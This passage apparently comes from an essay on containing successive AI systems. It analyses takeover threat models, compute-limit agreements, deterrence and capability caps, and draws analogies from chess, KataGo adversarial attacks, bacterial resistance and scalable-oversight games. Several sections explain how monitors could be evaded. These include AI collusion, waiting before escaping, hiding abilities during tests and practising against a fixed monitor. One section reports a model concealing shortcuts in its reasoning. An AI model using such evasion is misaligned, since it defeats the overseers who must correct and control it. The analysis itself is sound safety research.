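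Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that whether something counts as a "first" try is a matter of degree. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already gone there is hardly a first try. Putting an AI in charge of its developer's research is much closer to one, partly because the AI, unlike a rocket, may recognize whether it is being tested. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there were even two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, at least one would fail more often than not. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race each other through this period.

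He also described two ways to improve the odds. People can realistically test very similar situations beforehand, so that a critical try is less of a first try, or they can make the try less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy that keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Containment belongs mainly to the second approach. Even a container that held only long enough for people to notice an escape attempt and shut the system down would keep the try from being critical.

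A successor also faces the problem that lessons from the past may not carry over. It may know how people stopped its predecessor, but they may have changed their measures since, and its own attempt would be the first under the new conditions. One participant observed that each side gets only one try at a war, and that Germany's try in 1940 worked. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a successor might choose when to begin, and people who defeat it may have to face another.

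### Four ways AI systems could have a decisive advantage

Whether a try is critical depends on what the AI systems could do. Carlsmith warns that the phrase "critical try" covers even drinking from a new bottle of water, which might be poisoned, though nobody worries because the chance is tiny. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practicing under similar conditions with less at stake. Yudkowsky thinks such practice is impossible with superintelligence.

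He then asks when AI systems would first have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four types:

| Type of advantage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | One system copies and improves itself so fast that nothing else can oppose it |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over together, and are able to coordinate | AIs that run cyber defenses, supervise other AIs and control weapons all act together |
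| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if several agents sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | A war makes seizing power look worthwhile to many AIs at once |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | One AI escapes in one country, and six months later another escapes elsewhere without knowing about the first |

Carlsmith suggests preventing a unilateral advantage by keeping power widely spread and constantly improving the world's defenses. This becomes difficult if a single AI starts far ahead or improves very quickly.

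A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because the obvious defense against one powerful AI is another. Defending against an army that uses AI may require another army that uses AI, so AI agents come to control more and more power and could overwhelm people if they all cooperated. Carlsmith expects that if development continues, some group of agents will eventually be able to do this. People could delay it by relying less on AI agents for defense, or by preventing the agents from communicating privately. He considers the second measure promising for AIs somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that it would work for highly superintelligent ones.

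Cutting communication between agents does not remove a short-term correlation advantage, since they can still react to the same event. An accidental takeover is very unlikely if the agents would all have to act at the same moment, but the risk grows as the period in which they could act lengthens. A long-term correlation advantage would be more worrying if it existed, because a looser pattern of escapes would be enough, but it would also be easier to prevent, because people would have time to regain full control after one escape before the next.

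Defeating one AI can prompt others to try to seize power at the same time. Carlsmith notes that if people catch one AI seeking power, others may find themselves in a worse position and decide to act while they still can. titotal imagines several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs all going rogue as soon as news breaks that people have caught one. Defenders would then have no time to study the first system before the others acted, and a defeat would be most useful to them if they could keep it secret from other AIs for a while.

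Carlsmith roughly treats systems as one agent if they share a line of descent and are working toward the same outcome in the world. A surviving copy of a defeated AI would normally count as the same agent, and so would a new model that the old one had trained to share its goals. A rival company's model would not, even if its goals happened to be similar. To keep any single agent weak, people would therefore have to track everything descended from it.

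Most of this analysis concerns what AI systems choose to do with an opportunity. But Carlsmith adds that people also make a critical try when they rely on the belief that an AI is unable to do something. People who try to contain an AI rely on the belief that it is unable to escape.

### Whether only a superintelligence could stop a superintelligence

People could not avoid a coordination advantage if the only way to stop one superintelligent agent were to use another. Carlsmith examines this hypothesis in *Option control*, where he calls it "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

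1. A superintelligence would have strategies that people could not think of in advance, or could not recognize until too late.
2. Blocking those strategies takes abilities that people lack.
3. Only another superintelligent agent could supply them.
4. The guardian and the AI it guards could take over together if they chose to cooperate.

Even a guard as capable as the superintelligence might not be able to contain it. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The second could think of any particular plan the first might use, but there may be far too many plans to block. Watching for a theft in progress is easier than preventing every theft in advance, but it helps only if the guard can recognize the theft in time to stop it.

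The guardian also has to be trustworthy. To be sure it was not secretly helping the other AI, people would already need to know how to give a superintelligence reliable goals, and if they knew that, they would have less need to guard the AIs they built. Without that knowledge, they would face the original problem again, because they would have to detect collusion between two AIs that may be able to hide it from them. Carlsmith calls relying on such help "extremely dicey".

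Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that several superintelligences would settle their differences by bargaining, and that fear of disorder would not make them leave Earth and its sunlight to people. titotal expects conspiracies among AIs to be fragile, because even a rational AI can't be sure that its partners are rational, and an AI could gain a lot by betraying the others. This argument is reasonable for thousands of uneven systems built in different ways, but much weaker for two superintelligences that can assess each other accurately.

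Carlsmith's doubts about the hypothesis mostly concern the third step. He agrees that blocking a superintelligence will probably require superhuman ability, but thinks this ability need not come from a superintelligent agent. It might come from many weaker AIs working together, perhaps with people, or from specialized programs that pursue no goals of their own. People can also use tools whose properties they can check for themselves, such as a one-time pad, which keeps a message secret without an intelligent guardian. Defense may also be easier than attack in some areas.

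He also questions the fourth step. Two AIs may be strong enough to take over together but have no way to arrange it, for example because people control every channel between them.

These reasons suggest that the hypothesis could be false, but they don't show that it is. Carlsmith remains skeptical of any safety plan that depends on restricting a full superintelligence without trusted, better-than-human help. He puts more hope in AIs that are too weak to disempower humanity, given the measures against them, but strong enough to make people far more competent. People could restrict these systems first, then use them to develop better defenses and ways of checking the next generation. The plan's weakness is that each generation would depend on work by the one before it. A flaw that an early system introduced, by mistake or on purpose, could pass unnoticed into every later defense.

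The players in the Washington game faced a version of this choice when they switched off the other AI systems that might have opposed the hidden one. The shutdown removed their best defenders if those systems were trustworthy, or possible allies of the hidden AI if they were not. The players would have needed to know whether they could trust the systems before the emergency began.

Restrictions and hardening can deter an AI even when they are incomplete. People can also make cooperation more attractive, for example by offering an AI computing resources or some control over what happens to its copies in return for verifiable good behavior. Carlsmith expects such offers to work best on weaker systems, since an AI powerful enough to take over could seize whatever people were offering.

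An offer also has to be believable, and a highly capable AI should be good at telling a real one from a false one. Carlsmith notes that researchers have already made false offers to AI models in experiments. If people promised a defeated system something for revealing its plans and then broke the promise, a successor that read the records would have good reason to turn down the same offer. Records of a kept promise would be some of the best evidence people could give the successor that the offer was real.

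## The view that containment must come before the system exists

People can restrict, deter or bargain with an AI only once it exists. If a sufficiently capable successor could not be contained, as the pessimists argue, people's last chance to control it is when they decide whether to train it. On this view, they have to control the chips, training runs and research that would produce such a system.

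Restricting chips before a superintelligence exists means enforcing rules against the companies and governments that own the chips, rather than against a system that could read about earlier shutdowns and plan around them. The owners can look for ways around a rule, but they are no more intelligent than the people enforcing it.

The limit also has to leave a margin for error. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. Proposals differ on how long to wait. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Others want a halt with no fixed end.

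### An agreement to limit training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, describe such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The halt has to be global because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

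The main limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run). The coalition would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that much compute.

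To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and track new ones from the few companies that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit and about two weeks to reach the lower one.

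Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering.

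They include this ban reluctantly, because a limit on compute doesn't work for long without it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years it will have fallen by a factor of 100. A training run at the upper limit could then produce a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, and a run small enough to need no permission could produce what a run at the upper limit produces today. For comparison, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many used far less.

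A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed by as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery could come with little warning, and a completely different way of building AI might need so little compute that the agreement could not stop it.

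The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can find a data center by its power use, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. The estimate of how many researchers to watch also assumes that humans do the research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. They thought their plan, which mostly covers training, would be enough if governments adopted it promptly.

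Scher and colleagues list other ways the agreement could fail. A country could stay outside the coalition, or a member could run a secret project. A member could also break the agreement openly, and because the chips would still exist, it might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version, and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will even for that.

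If the agreement held, it would probably keep new systems weak enough for people to survive a failed containment attempt. Nobody knows how much training makes a system too dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limits low. Inspectors could discover that a training run had used too much compute, but not that a permitted run had produced something unexpectedly capable. The agreement would not remove a surviving copy of an earlier system, but it would make it harder for that copy to find enough unmonitored chips to train a stronger successor.

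### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses can stop the race to superintelligence, and rely on the fears of rival governments instead. A country that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project, by secretly disrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centers. Knowing this, no country would try to get far ahead.

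They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside those centers. They also want chip tracking, mainly to keep powerful AI away from terrorists.

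Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. He adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

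The point about hundreds of targets is convincing for physical attacks but weaker for covert ones, since a saboteur might need to disrupt only one training run. However, covert sabotage would usually only delay a project. The lack of a clear threshold is a problem for both, because a government would have to judge from outside when a rival's AI had become too dangerous, and even the rival's own developers might not know.

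MAIM also mainly deters a country from pulling ahead. If two countries advanced at the same speed, both could reach a level where a defeat was no longer survivable, without either making the bid for dominance that is supposed to provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of losing control to provoke sabotage too, but a government taking the same risk at home might find it hard to object.

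Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, none of which gives anyone total dominance. His proposal might make war less likely, but it places no limit on what anyone builds. For resilience, he recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for inspectors to find chips and for anyone to shut down an escaped system.

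The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also ultimately depends on force, since its members could move from sanctions to disrupting a violator's project. It would at least give them an agreed rule and inspection reports to act on. But if the violator were China or the United States, the other members would face the same credibility problem that Mazarr describes.

### Limits on how capable a model may become

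In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI ability more directly, by setting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* explains, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman think even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went too far beyond what people understand.

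Containment needs a system that people could still defeat, and a limit relative to human ability fits that need more closely than a compute limit does. But Altman and Brockman gave no number and left open who would enforce the limits.

They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI training as building ever better predictors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of *p*, the logarithm of its perplexity would be −ln *p*, which falls as *p* rises, so a lower score is better.

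Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 37%. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A company could therefore stop at an agreed score without knowing whether the next step would be survivable.

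Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. IT之家 reports the comparison he made with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general ability:

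| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

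Perplexity still has one advantage over compute, because it should fall when a more efficient pretraining algorithm lets a developer build a better model within a compute limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Tests of a finished model's abilities would also catch gains from reinforcement learning, but a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do. Each measure misses something, so a limit would be safer if a company had to stop when any one of them reached its threshold.

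Kaplan suggests combining ability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally to develop the next one. The delay could give people time to find a flaw before the model passes it to its successor.

At present the developer would be the first, and perhaps the only one, to know that a model had passed a limit. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's scores come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Microsoft used the same test, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819 for one of its models, which shows that companies can compare results if they choose to. Outside auditors can learn more, but they may not be able to tell the public. The nonprofit METR could publish its main conclusions about risk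 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

It is also unclear what would allow a company to go further. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, wants to keep misaligned AIs too weak to endanger the world. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz observes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

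### Objections to not building

The most common objection is that somebody else will build the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports slowing down, but in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that American companies can slow by no more than their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, the companies will never slow down.

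ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six or seven months, and that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China somewhat too. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because ChinaTalk still expects limits on American companies' compute to shrink their lead. It expects the lead to shrink less if they only delayed releasing new models, but that would do little for containment because the dangerous system would already exist inside the company.

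Companies could also evade a limit by relabeling their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute make AI more capable, so that governments or companies can restrict them. The simplest rule that is hard to evade would restrict everything an AI company does, including safety research. They propose a narrower definition that treats doubtful cases as work that makes AI more capable.

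A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Altman and Brockman point to scientific discoveries, new treatments and defense against cyberattacks, and many people could die during a delay of decades whom better medicine would have saved. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up useful AI, and that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting both. Whether it does also depends on how much of that risk a halt would remove.

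People who expect to learn from each defeat have another reason to object to a halt, which would stop them from studying somewhat stronger systems and using those systems for safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that relying on early AI researchers would be a gamble, because they may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy.

A failed halt could leave people worse off than gradual progress would. If countries kept making chips for ten years and then abandoned the agreement, developers could suddenly train far larger models, and people would have little experience with models of intermediate size. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

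## Do countermeasures keep working once the opponent has adapted?

If a halt fails, or governments never agree to one, people may have to contain a series of AI systems, each able to learn from the defeat of the last. In a simple model with purely illustrative numbers, the outcome depends heavily on how each defeat changes the next system's chances.

Suppose the first system escapes human control for good with probability *p*, and each defeat multiplies the next system's chance by *r*. If *r* is below 1, people gain more from a defeat than the next system does. The probability that people contain *n* systems in a row is

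(1 − *p*)(1 − *pr*)(1 − *pr*<sup>2</sup>) … (1 − *pr*<sup>*n*−1</sup>).

If *p* is 1%, this gives:

| *r* | Chance of containing 10 systems | Chance of containing 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 85% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 0% |

The first system is equally easy to contain in every row. When *r* is 1.5, the chance of escape reaches 100% by the thirteenth attempt. When *r* is fixed below 1, the total risk from an endless series of attempts is at most *p*/(1 − *r*), which is 2% when *r* is 0.5.

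Much of the disagreement about containing a successor is about *r*, and the halting theorem has no bearing on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would put *r* well above 1, because each system is more capable than the last and may know which measures to avoid. Christiano, Marks and titotal think people can keep it below 1, at least until AI systems become extremely capable. With safeguards that learning cannot weaken, such as a random password, nothing the successor has read would raise *r*. People who want to halt development are trying to reduce *n* instead.

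Uncertainty about *r* lowers the chance of containment. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the chance of containing ten systems is about 63%, compared with 90% when *r* is known to be 1, even though the average is the same.

The model's most serious omission is the possibility that an AI waits before trying to escape. Suppose greater ability makes each generation 1.5 times as likely to escape as the one before, while people learn enough from each defeated attempt to cut the chance by a third. The two effects cancel out, so *r* is 1, and if the first of ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, so do the other nine. But if the first nine systems behave well and only the tenth tries to escape, people have had no attempts to learn from, and the tenth has about a 38% chance of success.

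The model also treats every success as final, but people recovered from the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. And *r* may not be constant, because a countermeasure could hold for several generations and then fail completely once systems pass some level of ability.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems that are trying to escape, so most of the evidence comes from other contests in which one side adapted.

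### Chess and Go programs that overtook people

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 he lost the rematch 3½–2½ to an upgraded version. Kasparov had played six games against the earlier version, but IBM's engineers could study the same games and had a year to improve the machine.

Strong chess players of the time had methods for beating computers. A program looked a certain number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, so it could not detect a threat that would take longer to develop. Players therefore avoided sharp tactical fights and built up an advantage too slowly for the program to detect. They also played strange opening moves to take the program out of its stored "book" of good openings, so that it had to start calculating.

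IBM exploited a weakness in these methods in the last game of the rematch. Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice whose benefits came too slowly for most programs to calculate. Deep Blue's opening book contained the sacrifice, so the machine played it without having to calculate those benefits. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

The slow approach still worked for some years. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, used it to win two games against the program Deep Fritz. He then lost one game through a blunder and another after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which led to the kind of play computers were best at. The match ended 4–4. In 2006 he lost to a newer version of Deep Fritz running on an ordinary commercial computer, and nobody has played a major match of this kind since. Today a chess program on a phone can beat the best human players.

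Nobody had to teach the programs about anti-computer tactics for those tactics to become less effective. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and with efficient pruning, searching one move deeper, counting each side's move separately, takes roughly six times as much computing. A machine 1,000 times faster could therefore search about four moves deeper. Better pruning and better scoring of positions helped further. Each improvement left fewer plans whose results lay beyond a program's search. Secrecy would have protected the tactics only from programmers' deliberate fixes, such as the one in Deep Blue's opening book.

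Some countermeasures against AI could stop working as models improve. For example, a monitor that relies on a model being unable to plan far enough ahead to get around it will fail when a later model can. But people who contain an AI can set the conditions in their own favor beforehand, whereas the rules of chess give both sides equal pieces. With a large enough advantage, the weaker side can still win. A grandmaster should beat the best chess program in a slow game if the program starts without its queen.

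Go gives a more extreme example of one generation overtaking another. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero had learned only by playing against itself, without records of human games or its predecessor's games.

The score compares two AI systems rather than an AI and a container, so it matters most to plans in which an older, trusted AI guards a newer one. The old AlphaGo was better at Go than almost anyone alive, yet it lost all 100 games to the next generation. A guard one generation behind could be just as outmatched, unless the container gives it a large advantage.

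### A Go program that kept losing to bad players

Research on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, shows that opponents can still have a chance against a machine that is far ahead, although the cases so far suggest that they don't.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to make KataGo play badly. It practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The program had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query the copy for its move in any position.

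The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker never won another game with this trick.

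A new attacker trained against the corrected version of KataGo found a different weakness. When a large group of KataGo's own stones forms a ring, KataGo fails to recognize that the group is in danger until it is too late to save it. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

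Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by having the program practice from positions that contained rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker practiced against the retrained version, its win rate went back up to 92%, with only a slight change to the ring trick. This practice took 8% as much computing as the defense had.

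Another attacker found an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the move it needs to recover. KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to its training. A later attacker beat that version too, again with a ring of stones.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses of their own. In one, they repeated the cycle of attack and retraining nine times. In the other, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the blind spot. The table gives the results when each defended program examined 65,536 positions per move:

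| Defense | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096, even after the equivalent of 1,401 days of training on a single graphics chip. In the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they were known.

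What these results mean for containment depends on which side KataGo represents. They are encouraging if KataGo represents the dangerous AI. A system can be far better than people overall and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit, and learning from its defeats may not remove that weakness. Each trick stopped working once KataGo had trained on it, but searching for new tricks continued to work. People who had stopped one AI would then be wrong to rely on the same measure against its successor, but they might find a new one by testing the successor.

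KataGo could also represent an AI monitor, with the attacker as the system trying to get past it. Like KataGo, monitors are neural networks, so retraining one after every failure may still leave it open to small variations on the same attack.

People's chances of repeating the attackers' success depend on how much they can practice. KataGo's attackers could practice against a copy that never changed, and lose as many games as they liked. Developers can do the same with a model held in a laboratory, provided it doesn't recognize the tests and change its behavior. They can't do this with a system that has escaped with new abilities, and people might not survive many defeats. An AI would need similar practice to learn to beat a monitor. Developers can deny it that practice by limiting how often it can try, hiding the monitor's verdicts, and replacing the monitor often. Tseng and colleagues suggest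 a related defense, in which the defending program keeps changing while an attacker tries to learn its weaknesses.

Go also forces both players to keep playing. In the real world, an AI that suspected a trap could decline to take part, or wait until it understood what its opponent was trying to do.

The fixed rule against early passing worked better than any of the retraining because it completely removed one way of losing. But the researchers could write it only because they could state exactly what KataGo must not do. They had no simple rule for avoiding trouble with rings, and nobody can write a simple rule against deceiving people either.

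### Bacteria and rising doses of antibiotics

An opponent can also adapt without intelligence. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) watched bacteria spread across a plate 120 centimeters long and 60 wide, from a zone with no antibiotic into zones with progressively stronger doses. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters*, a review of such experiments, explains that the bacteria swam through a soft layer on top of the plate. Once they had used up the food in one zone, only mutants that could survive the next dose could move on.

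After 11 days, Baym and colleagues had bacteria growing at 1,000 times the dose that would have killed the original strain. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a later experiment with another antibiotic, in which each dose was five times as strong as the last. The bacteria reached the strongest zone within nine days, and some became more than 400 times as resistant as their ancestors.

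The smaller steps matter because each zone gives the survivors room to multiply before they face the next dose. Suppose a zone holds a billion bacteria, and one in 10 million has a mutation that lets it survive the next dose. About 100 can then move on, and their descendants fill the next zone and produce the next set of mutants. If the bacteria had to go straight from the first zone to the strongest dose and needed four such mutations at once, each would have a one in 10<sup>28</sup> chance of having them all. The billion bacteria would almost certainly all die.

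This picture is simplified, because a single mutation can sometimes give a great deal of resistance. But *Expansion of the bacterial front in the arena with antibiotics*, Eternal youth's news report on the 2016 experiment, states that adapting to weak doses made later adaptation to strong ones faster. *Bacterial motility can govern the dynamics of antibiotic resistance evolution* (Piskovsky and Oliveira, 2023) found in a mathematical model that the bacteria's ability to move can either speed up or slow down the evolution of resistance.

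The experiment suggests that strengthening a countermeasure gradually may help the opponent adapt. Each small increase removes the systems or behaviors it can catch and leaves the rest to develop further. A single large increase gives the opponent fewer chances to adapt in small steps, but people would have to develop strong measures in advance and hold them in reserve, and they would have less left to try if the increase failed.

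Baym and colleagues also found that some of the most resistant bacteria were stuck behind less resistant ones that had reached the food first. If something similar happened with AI, stopping the most visible system could make room for a more dangerous one behind it, so people should look for others before assuming they have beaten the strongest.

The comparison with bacteria is weakest for an AI that can plan. Bacteria can't prepare for a dose they haven't met, but a successor could prepare for a strong countermeasure without surviving a weaker version, by reading about it or working out that it probably exists. The comparison works better for training, which changes a model through many small steps and doesn't require the model to intend anything.

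Google found an example of this in a small training run that wasn't used for any released model. A penalty for taking improper shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This example is more directly relevant to containment than the bacteria are, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to monitor it. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google therefore avoids training its models directly against its monitors.

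### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring what happens when a weaker AI guards a stronger one. The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it. They gave each model a rating for each role using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

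1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is about 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with a separate score for general ability, based on how people rated the models' answers on a public website.

There were four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a weaker model has to pick the right one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another tries to find it. Wargames is the closest to containment. An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

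From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work against a system 400 points ahead of the original Guard in general ability:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in Debate, so that figure's large lead over the others is less impressive than it looks. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

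In Wargames, more capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not do noticeably better than weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models were better at writing malicious code that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This is a little encouraging for monitoring, although the backdoors were simpler than real ones and people could often spot them.

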